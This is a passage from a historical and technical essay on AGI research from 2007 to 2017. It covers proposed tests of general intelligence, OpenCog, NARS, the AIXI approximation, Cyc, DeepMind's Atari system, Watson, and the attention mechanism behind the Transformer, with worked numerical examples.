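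This conclusion is convenient for a project without impressive results. If the hypothesis is true, a team on the right path and a team on a hopeless one would both score badly for years, so their scores could not be used to tell them apart. Goertzel and Wigmore admitted that they had proved nothing and said they would celebrate if someone found a good measure. The comparison with the brain only partly supports their hypothesis. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented under their article that planning depends on several processes working together, but that damage to one small area can cause one particular symptom, which suggests that parts of the human mind can keep working when others fail.

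Another reader, Josh Jordan, asked why the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia was not a measure that is hard to game. Goertzel replied that small improvements would come from adjusting existing compression programs, which would not lead to anything interesting, while a human-like mind connected to a compressor would probably do very well. He suspected that progress between these two extremes might not be feasible. This answer is easier to check than the general hypothesis, because it would be wrong if programs gained other abilities as they steadily got better at predicting text.

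### Tests that a specialist would fail

In the discussion that followed the article, Russell Wallace suggested testing many abilities together, arguing that a single test is of little use for something general by definition. Goertzel answered that the result then depends on how much weight each task gets. For example, if one system scores 90 on language and 30 on physical tasks, and another scores 50 and 60, the first has the higher average with equal weights, 60 to 55. If physical tasks count double, the second is ahead by about 57 to 50.

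Adams, Arel and colleagues nevertheless tried to design a broad set of tests in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The twelve authors, including Goertzel and Joscha Bach, had begun the work around an October 2009 workshop in Tennessee. They required, among other things, that a general system handle new tasks without people having to reprogram it. They rejected Deep Blue by this standard, along with Watson, the IBM program that had beaten two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. To use Watson's technology in a call centre, engineers would have to reprogram much of it and have people score relevant data, which Adams and colleagues compared to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

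One of their proposed tests was to learn video games that the system's developers had not seen. The system would receive only the picture and sound, operate the ordinary controls, and discover the rules by playing, with the score serving as something like pleasure or pain. They thought even Pong might be too hard as a first game. Another test came from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot would have to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, and ask questions if necessary. Its manufacturer could store the details of every coffee machine on sale, but not a separate sequence of movements for every machine in every kitchen.

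Adams and colleagues recognised that developers could cheat on a long list of tasks by writing a separate program for each task and adding a simple selector that runs the right one. They called this the "big switch statement". To make this difficult, they wanted a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in a setting not chosen in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. Many of the tasks would also involve learning, so even the separate programs would need to be quite flexible.

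They listed 14 areas of competence, from perception and memory to social interaction, and suggested a rough scale. Performing well on tasks covering a quarter of these areas, in several settings, would be interesting progress. Half would be very substantial progress, and 90 per cent would mean the system's makers were almost there. This scale does not fit well with the "tricky cognitive synergy" Goertzel had described a year earlier. If he was right, a system with half the necessary components will fail most of the tests, then improve suddenly as the last components are added. If scores rise steadily as developers add abilities, the components depend on one another less than he supposed.

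Voss preferred to look at how a system came to perform a task. He planned to have his system watch simulated security cameras. It would learn what a normal scene looks like by exposure, learn to recognize minor disturbances from a few samples, and raise the highest alarm for anything else. It would scan at low resolution and look more closely when something seemed wrong. Voss acknowledged that other programs had done this many times, but his was meant to do this and other tasks without being programmed for each one. As he put it, "It is not what is being done, but how it is done." The same output could thus be evidence of general intelligence in one system and not in another, which is reasonable if general intelligence means the ability to learn. Judges would then need to know a system's history as well as its score.

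### Preschool before Wikipedia

In his account of a visit to Google, Goertzel explained that Novamente's systems would start with perceptual and social data from virtual worlds and only later receive knowledge from Wikipedia and other texts.

The main reason for this order was the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how a program's symbols come to mean anything to it. Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, employed trained staff to type in common-sense knowledge as logical formulas. Voss and Legg asked whether facts about cats and dogs could be meaningful to a computer that had never seen or interacted with an animal. Pennachin and Goertzel thought Cyc's knowledge might one day be useful to a mature AGI, but that it covered only a small part of what a mind needs.

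They proposed that systems learn from experience instead. A 2007 article by Goertzel in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, summarised by Proulx (2007), gave talking parrots as an example of the pupils he wanted to place in Second Life. Each parrot would have its own knowledge and habits and a program for learning language, with a built-in motive to use words correctly. A virtual baby could come later and would explore its surroundings in pursuit of its own goals. It would lack the inborn tendencies that help human babies learn, but having thousands of human players as teachers might make up for this.

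The next stage was a simulated preschool. According to a summary of Goertzel and Bugaj's *AGI Preschool* (2009), the Turing test is too difficult for an early system because it requires an adult's knowledge. A preschool requires much less knowledge but still many kinds of ability. Adams and colleagues described a version with a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, an area for ball games, and places to handle objects or act out roles. A robot could attend a physical preschool, or a virtual agent a software one.

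The sample tasks show why they valued this setting. In one, the system learns to build a pyramid of blocks from imitation and rewards, and should learn faster if a teacher also gives spoken instructions. To use the instructions, it has to connect words with objects and movements. In another, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. The right answer is the red box, but a system that only tracks the ball will choose the blue one. Child psychologists already had many tests like this, so developers could compare a system with children of different ages.

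Pennachin and Goertzel planned to begin the main phase of interactive teaching only after they had fully engineered Novamente, so a delay in the design would also delay any evidence about the teaching. AGI researchers also disagreed about the order of the lessons. Voss wanted to reach the learning ability of higher primates or young children first, and called work on language, robotics or formal logic a "costly sideshow" at that stage. Adams and colleagues declined to prescribe an order, and noted that researchers who built systems around logic often preferred to start with language and reasoning and leave perception until later.

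It was also unclear how much sensory experience a system needs. Voss thought a simple virtual world would do, and pointed out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, were highly intelligent. These cases show that intelligence can develop or survive with very limited senses or movement. But Keller could touch things and get answers from a teacher, so her case does not show whether reading alone would be enough.

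### What Google was aiming at

Larry Page's remarks about an ultimate search engine had led some people to suspect that Google was secretly building an AGI. When Goertzel gave a talk there on 30 May 2007, Peter Norvig, the company's director of research, introduced him with a joke about the rumour. As Goertzel remembered it, Norvig said that Page had asked whether Google should be doing something about strong AI, so Norvig opened the company's project-planning software, modified it to accept dates further in the future, and entered "Human-level intelligence" for the year 2030. Norvig added that within an hour a colleague had entered a version for the Macintosh, due 90 days later.

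Goertzel took the date half seriously and wondered whether a goal 23 years away was a polite way of leaving the problem to somebody else. His own timetable was much shorter. Two years later, The New Atlantis (2009) reported from a conference where he recalled a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said he now had just seven years left. The singularity is a hoped-for or feared period of extremely rapid change after machines overtake human intelligence. Goertzel had given the ten-year estimate on the condition that people really tried.

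Goertzel did not think Google was trying to build an AGI. It hired people for their ability to write software, and its approach to AI relied on masses of text, clicks and maps. An AGI researcher, unnamed by Goertzel, had interviewed there and found the company much more interested in his programming than in his research. Goertzel agreed that an AGI would require excellent engineering and plenty of data, but he did not think a "great coding + lots of data" mentality would be enough. He predicted that if Google ever had an AGI, "they will buy it rather than build it". In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which was trying to build one.

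Goertzel's account is useful evidence of how one visitor saw Google in 2007, but it rests on a talk, some conversations and a friend's story. He was also competing for the same goal with far less money, and he said that Google's attitude suited his business. One reader supported his conclusion with an example from Google Translate, which had apparently translated a canal lock into Spanish using the word for a lock that opens with a key. The mistake resembles Bar-Hillel's pen example and suggests that the system was not drawing on much knowledge of canals. It does not show whether better methods of the same kind would have learned to distinguish the two meanings.

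Voss gave a more general explanation for the lack of effort. In the 2007 chapter he wrote that 80 per cent of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80 per cent thought a human-level machine was impossible or very far away. Of those who remained, 80 per cent worked on specialised projects for commercial or academic reasons, since results came sooner, and 80 per cent of the others had a poor conceptual framework. This would leave 16 out of 10,000 researchers. The figures are not survey results, and Voss called them a caricature with more than a grain of truth.

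The commercial part of the argument has a sound basis. A company with one problem to solve can use any shortcut that works, while a general system has to use some of its capacity for everything else. Voss wrote that if Deep Blue's designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases, it would not have beaten the world chess champion, all other things being equal. In the later article he made the same point about a dedicated Go machine and an equally powerful AGI. Each customer therefore gets a better product from a specialized system, and nobody pays for the general one. Even projects that begin with AGI as their goal can change direction when they need income. Novamente's unfinished software was already analysing genetic data for a company called Biomind.

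Voss thought that specialised work would eventually converge with work on AGI, but that without deliberate guidance this would probably be slow and inefficient. He was therefore arguing that a dedicated project would reach AGI faster and more efficiently, which is a weaker claim than that AGI is impossible without one.

### Useful tools, large data and many small parts

Norvig told Goertzel that he saw himself as building useful tools that would speed up everyone's work, including that of future AGI researchers. The argument about parsers doesn't refute this, because a search engine can help someone design a mind without becoming part of it. Pennachin and Goertzel agreed that narrow AI supplied examples, inspiration and tools, but disagreed with Norvig about how much work this would leave to be done.

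Two years later Norvig and two colleagues at Google made a bolder argument about data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009). They wrote that problems involving human beings, such as understanding language, had not been reduced to neat formulas like those of physics. They pointed out that even an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. Pereira (2009) wrote on Google's research blog that researchers should stop acting as if their goal was to write extremely elegant theories, and should embrace complexity and make use of data.

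The method depends on the records people produce when they do a task for their own reasons. Translators, for example, produce millions of documents in two languages, and a program can learn from these how people translate. *Labelled* data, in which someone has marked every noun and verb or written down what every page is about, is cleaner but expensive to produce. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* advised researchers to "follow the data" and choose methods that can learn from unlabelled text, because there is so much more of it. Text from unfiltered web pages contains spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but Halevy and colleagues thought its quantity could make up for this.

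They were writing about language and similar problems, and did not say that such a program would become generally intelligent. But their argument weakened one reason for a special design, Goertzel's assumption that people would have to understand cognition before they could build it. If a program can extract complicated regularities that its makers cannot state, its makers may not need a theory of everything it learns. Their examples could not show whether learning from text would ever produce reasoning, planning or learning in new situations, and nobody in 2009 knew how far this approach would go.

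Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave a third reply in 2008, when he debated the future of AI with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson thought that people overrated grand designs, and that a system would become capable mainly by having a lot of specific knowledge and many specific skills. On this view, general ability accumulates from many people's contributions, much as an economy becomes productive through many firms and inventions, and no single project has to discover the secret of intelligence.

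Hanson and the AGI researchers partly agreed about the role of specialised abilities. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that human intelligence is "not all that general", since much of it consists of special abilities for vision, movement, language and dealing with other people. They expected any AGI with limited resources to have specialised parts too. Adams and colleagues did not rule out that the human mind is something like a big switch statement, which selects different code for each case, though they did not want to encourage that approach. The two sides disagreed over whether specialised parts from separate makers can work together. Firms in an economy can do so because they use common money, contracts and standards. Narrow AI programs had nothing comparable, and Pennachin and Goertzel had found that they needed to rebuild the parts to give them a common language.

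### The premise of separate engineering

Nearly every argument for treating AGI as a separate project relied on the fact that, at the time, people engineered each narrow AI system separately. Voss wrote that customers' needs were being met mainly by systems built for each domain and application. Adams and colleagues made the same point about Watson and Deep Blue. Pennachin and Goertzel noted that there were programs for chess and for checking particular kinds of proof, but none for logical and mathematical reasoning in general.

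This was a fair description of the field, but it did not have to remain true. If a single system learned many tasks from data, without its makers writing a separate program for each, there would be no separate parser, planner and translator to connect. The training procedure might produce the common representation of knowledge that Pennachin and Goertzel had tried to design by hand. Their argument that isolated parts do not fit together could be correct and still not apply to such a system.

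The commercial argument could also come to favour general systems. Voss expected AGI to save companies the expense of solving every problem anew, because its developers could find a general solution once. While no general system worked, that saving was distant and specialised systems were cheaper. But if one learned system handled translation, search and customer service tolerably well, a company would have reason to improve it for all its products at once. The company could then move towards generality for profit, whether or not it was interested in AGI. Such a system would still be less efficient, as Voss described, but cheaper computing could make the inefficiency acceptable.

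A high score from a program written for the test reveals little about its other abilities. Goertzel gave the example of programs that solve the verbal analogies found in intelligence tests. People who are good at analogies tend to have other useful abilities, but those programs had none. A high score would be better evidence if nobody had prepared the system for the test, and high scores on many such tests would be better still. Developers would have to make sure that the system's data did not contain the answers.

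Several of Voss's objections would still apply. A system that learned a thousand tasks in one long training run might still be unable to learn another while in use, a limitation of batch learning that Voss had criticized. People might still be choosing its data and setting its goals. It might learn words only from other words, without connecting them to objects such as a parrot, ball or block. Such a system could meet the performance definition of AGI but not the learning definition. To go further, it would need a new design only if engineers could not add the missing abilities to the existing one.

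## 2007 to 2016: what AGI projects and language systems each produced

In 2007 the advocates of separate AGI projects had several designs but few results. Pennachin and Goertzel admitted that none of the approaches in their book had been "terribly successful yet" as general intelligence. By 2016 some of these designs had become working programs, so they can be compared with what specialised work produced in the same period.

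### A dog that could answer questions

As Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues recount in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), Novamente's developers released much of their software in 2008 as an open-source system called OpenCog. OpenCog keeps its knowledge in a network called the Atomspace. Links can connect to other links as well as to objects, so the network can hold a statement about a statement, such as "Jane believes that the ball is red". Processes for reasoning, learning and directing attention can all read and change the network, which gives them the common representation that Pennachin and Goertzel had found necessary.

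The team's clearest demonstration was a dog in a virtual world. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2008) described how a person could teach such an animal by demonstrating a behaviour, rewarding good attempts and correcting it as it moved. In *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2010) then gave the dog some ability to use English.

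A user might ask, "What is next to the tree?" A parser worked out the grammar, and hand-written rules turned the result into a pattern with a blank, "*something* is next to the tree." The program searched the dog's stored perceptions for a match, found that the red ball was next to the tree, and turned that fact into an English sentence modelled on sentences it had stored earlier. If it found a match but could not produce a sentence, the dog replied, "I know the answer, but I don't know how to say it."

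The dog could also use its surroundings to interpret a sentence. If a user said "From here I can see a tree and a ball" and then "Grab it", a standard method for interpreting pronouns suggested the tree first. The dog's program rejected the tree, because nobody can grab a tree, and chose the ball. Bar-Hillel had asked for this kind of knowledge about the whole world in 1960, while the dog's program had it only for a garden with a few toys.

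The dog could answer a question only if it had directly perceived the answer. It would say that it didn't know which ball was Bob's unless somebody had told it. Goertzel and colleagues had not yet connected OpenCog's reasoning program to the dog, and they listed attention control and the creation of new concepts as other missing parts. The demonstration did not test Goertzel's theory of cognitive synergy, since most of the processes that were supposed to help one another were absent.

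The project was also very small. *Integration of Language Comprehension with Virtual Agent Control in OpenCog* (Araújo, 2009) proposed the connection between language and the dog's behaviour for Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays students to write open-source software. OpenCog later proved slow and hard to use, particularly when developers connected it to neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many internal weights. Some of the developers eventually rebuilt it almost from scratch as Hyperon.

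### One logic for everything

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) relies on a single method where OpenCog combines many. Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS therefore treats none of its beliefs as certain, and gives each one two numbers. If the system has *w* pieces of evidence about a statement, of which *w*⁺ are favourable, then

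frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*  and  confidence = *w* / (*w* + 1)

After ten swans, nine of them white, "swans are white" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. After a single white swan, the frequency is 1 but the confidence is only 0.5. New evidence changes both numbers. NARS must also divide its processing time among many questions, so it works on them in small steps, favours those with high priority, and may later replace a quick answer with a better one.

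In 2015 researchers at Facebook published 20 types of simple question that they thought any system for understanding language should be able to answer. *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) solving the Facebook AI Research bAbI tasks* (Hammer, 2015) reports tests of NARS on examples of each type. In one example, a football fits in a suitcase and a box of chocolates is smaller than the football. NARS concluded, with a confidence of 0.73, that the chocolates would fit in the suitcase. The sentence about the box in the pen requires similar reasoning about sizes.

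Hammer supplied the rule that if A fits in B and B fits in C, then A fits in C. He also wrote every sentence in NARS's logical notation, so the system did not have to understand English. Even with this help, some answers were poor. In one problem, Daniel picked up a football, dropped it, and then took some milk and an apple. NARS gave the number of things he was holding as one and named the football. Hammer accepted "one" as meaning "at least one", which was reasonable, but the football was wrong because Daniel had dropped it. The exercise shows that one small set of inference rules can cover many kinds of problem once a person has put the problems in a suitable form. It used only a few examples of each type, so it does not provide a success rate.

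Later versions of NARS learned from their own actions. In *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (2022), Hammer compared one version with a standard reinforcement learning method on Pong, Space Invaders and a robot in a grid. The two did about equally well when the current observation was enough to choose an action, and NARS did better when it was not.

### An ideal agent on a workstation

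Marcus Hutter's theory of ideal agents, called AIXI, starts from an agent that knows nothing about its environment except what it has observed. The agent considers every computer program that could have produced those observations. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter explanations count for more, and chooses the action with the highest weighted reward. For a single step ahead,

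value of action *a* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × (the reward that program *q* predicts after *a*)

where the sum runs over all programs *q* that fit the observations so far. Suppose only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and predicts 1 point for going left, and the other is 12 bits long and predicts 3 points for going right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so left is worth 4 × 1 = 4 and right is worth 1 × 3 = 3, and the agent goes left. The full theory looks many steps ahead. No computer can run it, because the number of programs is infinite.

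*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) described a version of AIXI that a computer could run. This version replaced the set of all possible programs with a weighted mixture of simple models, each of which predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. It also sampled a limited number of possible futures, whereas AIXI examines every one.

In one of their tests, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening deducts 1 point and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, opening the safer-looking door scores 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so the agent should listen again. If the second sound agrees with the first, the chance of being right rises to about 97 per cent and opening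 the door scores about 6.7 points on average. Nobody gave the agent these probabilities or told it what the actions did. It learned to play nearly perfectly from 25,000 steps of experience.

| Task | Steps of experience needed to play nearly perfectly | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Tiger behind a door | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
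| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The agent approached the best possible score on all eight small tasks. The ninth and hardest task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could sense only nearby walls and food, and any ghosts in a direct line. It learned to find food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues ran the agent on one workstation and adjusted settings such as the length of memory for each task. They wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. The agent was general in the sense that the same method learned nine unrelated tasks, but the tasks had to be simple.

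### Two thousand years of typing

Cyc is the best test of whether people can enter general knowledge by hand, because it had far more time and money than the other projects. Doug Lenat started it in 1984. According to an essay by Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicted that once people had entered enough common sense, the system would begin to learn by reading texts and running its own experiments.

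Lenat (1995) gave examples of the statements his staff entered: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By then they had entered about a million such statements in roughly a hundred person-years, according to the abstract of *CYC*.

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the method in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). Staff read ordinary texts and looked for places where a writer relied on the reader's knowledge. For example, in "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". Staff then recorded that animals have heads and barns have roofs, and less obvious facts, such as that two horses do not share a head.

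Cyc could combine these statements to draw conclusions and list every step of its reasoning. Given that a person sees their daughter take her first step, it could infer that the person is smiling, because people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, and people are happy when those they love accomplish something. Its designers also had an answer to part of Bar-Hillel's objection that a machine cannot store the endless facts people infer. With 10,000 kinds of living thing, there are about 100 million statements of the form "no moose is a mouse". Cyc's staff replaced them with a biological classification and one rule, which assumes that two groups do not overlap unless one is part of the other.

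The independent learning that Lenat expected never came. By 2023 Cyc contained tens of millions of hand-written statements and had taken about 2,000 person-years. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), from the US defence research agency DARPA, called the effort impressive but found that it had not produced a generally useful common-sense service. One reason was that questions in ordinary language never quite matched Cyc's precise concepts. Companies found some uses for it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc had identified a possible case of insider dealing from an old organisational chart, by inferring that two people who had sat next to each other knew each other. Even then, the vendor's staff interviewed experts and entered new knowledge for each customer.

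Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, considers Cyc neither a success nor a failure and expects it to seem more important in hindsight. Liu, in *Cyc*, finds no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years and $200 million, and complains of the company's secrecy. Both can be right about Cyc's worth, but Lenat's own prediction, which was specific enough to test, failed.

### DeepMind and the Atari games

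Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the declared aim of building AGI. Legg had studied under Hutter and had suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel. Joel Veness and David Silver, two of the researchers behind the AIXI approximation, later joined the company. DeepMind wanted its systems to learn from raw experience, instead of starting with typed-in knowledge or, as Goertzel had, a detailed plan of a mind's parts.

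The company's first well-known system learned to play games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. Mnih and colleagues (2013) described it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network received the last four images from the screen and estimated, for each possible movement of the joystick, how many points would follow. The system usually chose the movement with the highest estimate and sometimes tried a random one. Training then moved each estimate towards a target:

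target = points just received + 0.99 × the highest estimate for the next screen

Suppose the network estimates that moving left is worth 5 points. The system moves left, scores 1 point, and reaches a screen whose best move the network also values at 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so training raises the original estimate slightly. Over millions of moves, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the points those moves made possible. The system also stored its recent experience and trained on random samples from it, because successive screens are so similar that learning from them in order works badly.

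In 2013 the system beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. In 2015 the team reported results for 49 games in the journal *Nature*. Counting random play as zero, the system reached at least 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. On Breakout, in which a player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it scored 401 points to the tester's 32. On Ms. Pac-Man it reached about 13 per cent of the tester's level, and on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, it scored nothing.

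This was very close to the video-game test that Adams and colleagues had proposed three years earlier. DeepMind had chosen the system's settings using five of the games and kept them for the rest, so its success did not depend on engineering it separately for each game. But each game needed a new network, trained from scratch on about 38 days' worth of play, so the network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. DeepMind had a general method for training networks that each played one game, and the parts of that method came from older work on reinforcement learning and image recognition.

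Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, when only the results for seven games were public. This only partly bore out Goertzel's prediction that Google would buy an AGI rather than build one, because Google bought a research group. It then funded that group's work, so the difference between buying and building is less clear than he had supposed.

Voss and Jovanović describe DeepMind as only nominally working on AGI, and complain that companies try to beat humans at some game to attract funding. DeepMind's most famous result of the period lends some support to this complaint. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one, but AlphaGo could only play Go. However, methods that work on one hard problem may be useful for the next, and researchers can use a game to test a method easily and precisely.

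### Watson at the quiz and in the clinic

IBM's Watson combined information retrieval and language processing better than any other system of its time. David Ferrucci's team built it to play Jeopardy, an American quiz show in which contestants respond to clues on any subject. Watson stored about 200 million pages of text and ran on 90 servers without an internet connection.

One clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer is Chicago, with O'Hare and Midway. Watson first analysed the clue to decide what kind of answer to look for. It then searched its texts for words from the clue and collected possible answers from the results, including Chicago and Toronto. More than a hundred small programs, called scorers, then assessed the evidence for each candidate. Some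 compared the wording of passages with the clue, and others checked whether the candidate was the right kind of thing, or whether dates and places fitted.

A final program combined the scores into one probability. It had learned from thousands of old clues how much weight to give each scorer. The table below shows a hypothetical example with only three scorers, using invented scores and weights that give about the same result as the real contest.

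| Evidence | Weight | Chicago | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages about airports, heroes and battles | 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is a city | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Is in the United States | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Chicago's weighted total is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.9 and Toronto's is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. If the program converts each total *x* with the formula 1/(1 + e^(3 − *x*)), Chicago gets 11 per cent and Toronto 14 per cent. Watson answered "Toronto". It gave the category little weight because category titles in Jeopardy are often a poor guide to the kind of answer expected. A person would have known that this title did indicate the kind of answer. Watson's low confidence was useful, however, since it had bet only $947.

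Watson won the two-game match in February 2011 with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the two most successful players in the show's history. Speed on the buzzer helped, but Watson could not have won without answering difficult questions on a wide range of subjects.

IBM then tried to use the technology in medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise on cancer treatment, and stopped the project before using the system on patients. The University of Texas auditors who reported this in 2017 examined contracts and spending, not the quality of the advice. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from a different system, Watson for Oncology, and that doctors had trained it largely on invented patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to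 sell most of its health data business.

The quiz had given Watson thousands of short questions, each with one agreed answer. A cancer patient's record is long and incomplete, doctors may disagree about the best treatment, and nobody learns for months whether it worked. Watson's general method of searching and scoring could carry over to medicine, but its scorers, weights and training examples had to change, as Adams and colleagues had expected.

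### Features that nobody wrote

Watson's engineers had to devise most of its scorers themselves. People also had to choose which features of a sentence a translation system should consider. Between 2013 and 2016, neural networks began to learn such features from data.

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published a fast method for turning each word into a *vector*, a list of a few hundred numbers. Older programs often treated words as unrelated symbols, so "cat" was no more similar to "dog" than to "Tuesday". Mikolov's program started with random numbers and adjusted them until the vectors were good at predicting which words occurred near each other. "Cat" and "dog" ended up with similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences.

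Differences between the vectors also had meaning. In a simplified version with two numbers per word, "man" might be (2, 1), "woman" (2, 4) and "king" (5, 1). Then king − man + woman = (5, 4), and the nearest word would be "queen". Nobody had programmed in facts about sex or royalty. Word vectors still could not solve Bar-Hillel's problem, since "pen" had the same vector whether it meant a writing tool or a playpen.

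Translation requires a system to handle whole sentences. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, also at Google, trained one network to read an English sentence word by word into a single long vector and another to write a French sentence from it. Their system scored 34.8 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for an older type of system made of separately designed parts. In the same year Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed the need to fit a long sentence into one vector. Before writing each word, their network calculated how relevant every word of the original was, perhaps 0.8 for one noun and 0.1 for each of its neighbours, and used these weights to average the words' vectors. They called this mechanism *attention*, and it later became the basis of the Transformer.

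Google began to replace its translation system with a neural one in September 2016. In its tests on simple, isolated sentences, human judges found about 60 per cent fewer errors than with the old system. In November, Google researchers reported that one network could translate between several languages if a marker at the start of the text indicated the target language. After training on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, it could also translate Portuguese to Spanish, although its training had included no examples of that pair. The network must have learned something that the languages had in common. Pennachin and Goertzel had tried to design a common representation by hand, whereas this one came from training and served only for translation.

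### How much the failures count

Neither route had produced a system with general ability by the end of 2016. Goertzel's ten-year estimate also ran out then, but it depended on people trying his approach on a large scale, which hardly anyone had done.

A small team's failure to complete a design with few resources is only weak evidence against the design. If the team has a 2 per cent chance of completing a correct design in ten years, and no chance of completing a wrong one, then someone who initially thought the design had a 50 per cent chance of being right should still put it at 49.5 per cent after the team fails. The AIXI approximation had one workstation, and OpenCog relied partly on students and volunteers. The neural networks of 2016 were also based on decades-old ideas that had worked poorly until researchers had faster computers and more data.

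Small budgets do not fully explain these projects' failures. More money would have made OpenCog faster, but its developers' decision to rebuild it suggests that part of the problem was its design. Voss and Jovanović, who favour dedicated AGI projects, think that most earlier attempts of this kind were too modular and lacked a deep theory of learning. Cyc's 2,000 person-years were a serious trial of entering knowledge by hand, so its failure is much stronger evidence against that method than the other projects' failures are against theirs.

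Watson's troubles in medicine supported the AGI researchers' claim that even an impressive specialised system does not easily become a general one. But much of their case assumed that people would have to engineer each ability separately, and that was becoming less true. DeepMind used one learning method for 49 games, and Google used one network to translate several languages. These systems were still narrow by the definition used here, since the network that translated Portuguese could not answer a quiz question, and Google would have had to train another network for that.

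## 2017 to 2020: how a translation method became a general-purpose model

Google's 2016 translation network was slow to train because it processed each sentence one word at a time. It was a *recurrent* network, which updates a running summary of the text after every word, so it cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. The chips that train neural networks can do thousands of calculations at once, and a recurrent network leaves much of that capacity idle.

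In June 2017 eight researchers at Google removed this bottleneck. Their design, the Transformer, dropped the recurrent part of earlier networks and kept attention, the mechanism those networks had used to weigh the relevance of each word (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*). After three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors, it scored 41.8 on a standard test of English-to-French translation. The 2014 model by Sutskever, Vinyals and Le had scored 34.8.

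### Attention, step by step

The word vectors of 2013 represented "pen" with the same list of numbers in every text. A Transformer starts with a similar vector but adjusts it over several layers to fit the surrounding words, such as "box" in Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen."

In each layer, the network multiplies every word's vector by three tables of learned numbers to produce three more vectors. The *query* of "pen" determines which words will affect it. The *key* of "box" determines how strongly "box" matches other words' queries, and the *value* of "box" is the information it passes on. In this example, the query of "pen" is (1, 2, 0, 1), and the only words considered are "box", "in" and "pen" itself.

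| Word | Key | Match with the query | Match ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (3, 0) |
| in | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 3) |
| pen | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

To get the match for "box", the network multiplies the query and the key number by number and adds the results: 1×2 + 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×0 = 4. It divides this by the square root of the vectors' length, which keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

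weight of word *j* = e^(score of *j*) / (the sum of e^(score) over all the words)

Finally, it averages the values using these weights. The first number in the average is 0.67×3 + 0.24×0 + 0.09×1 = 2.1, and the second is 0.8. The network adds this average to the vector for "pen", so what it stores for "pen" now depends mostly on "box". In "The ink in the pen had dried", the same steps would draw on "ink" and give a different result.

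The numbers here are invented, and real vectors have hundreds of entries or more. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight or sixteen of these calculations side by side in each layer, each with its own tables. They used six layers to read the original and six to write the translation. When they examined a trained network, two of the calculations seemed to connect the word "its" with whatever it referred to, although nobody had given the network a rule about pronouns.

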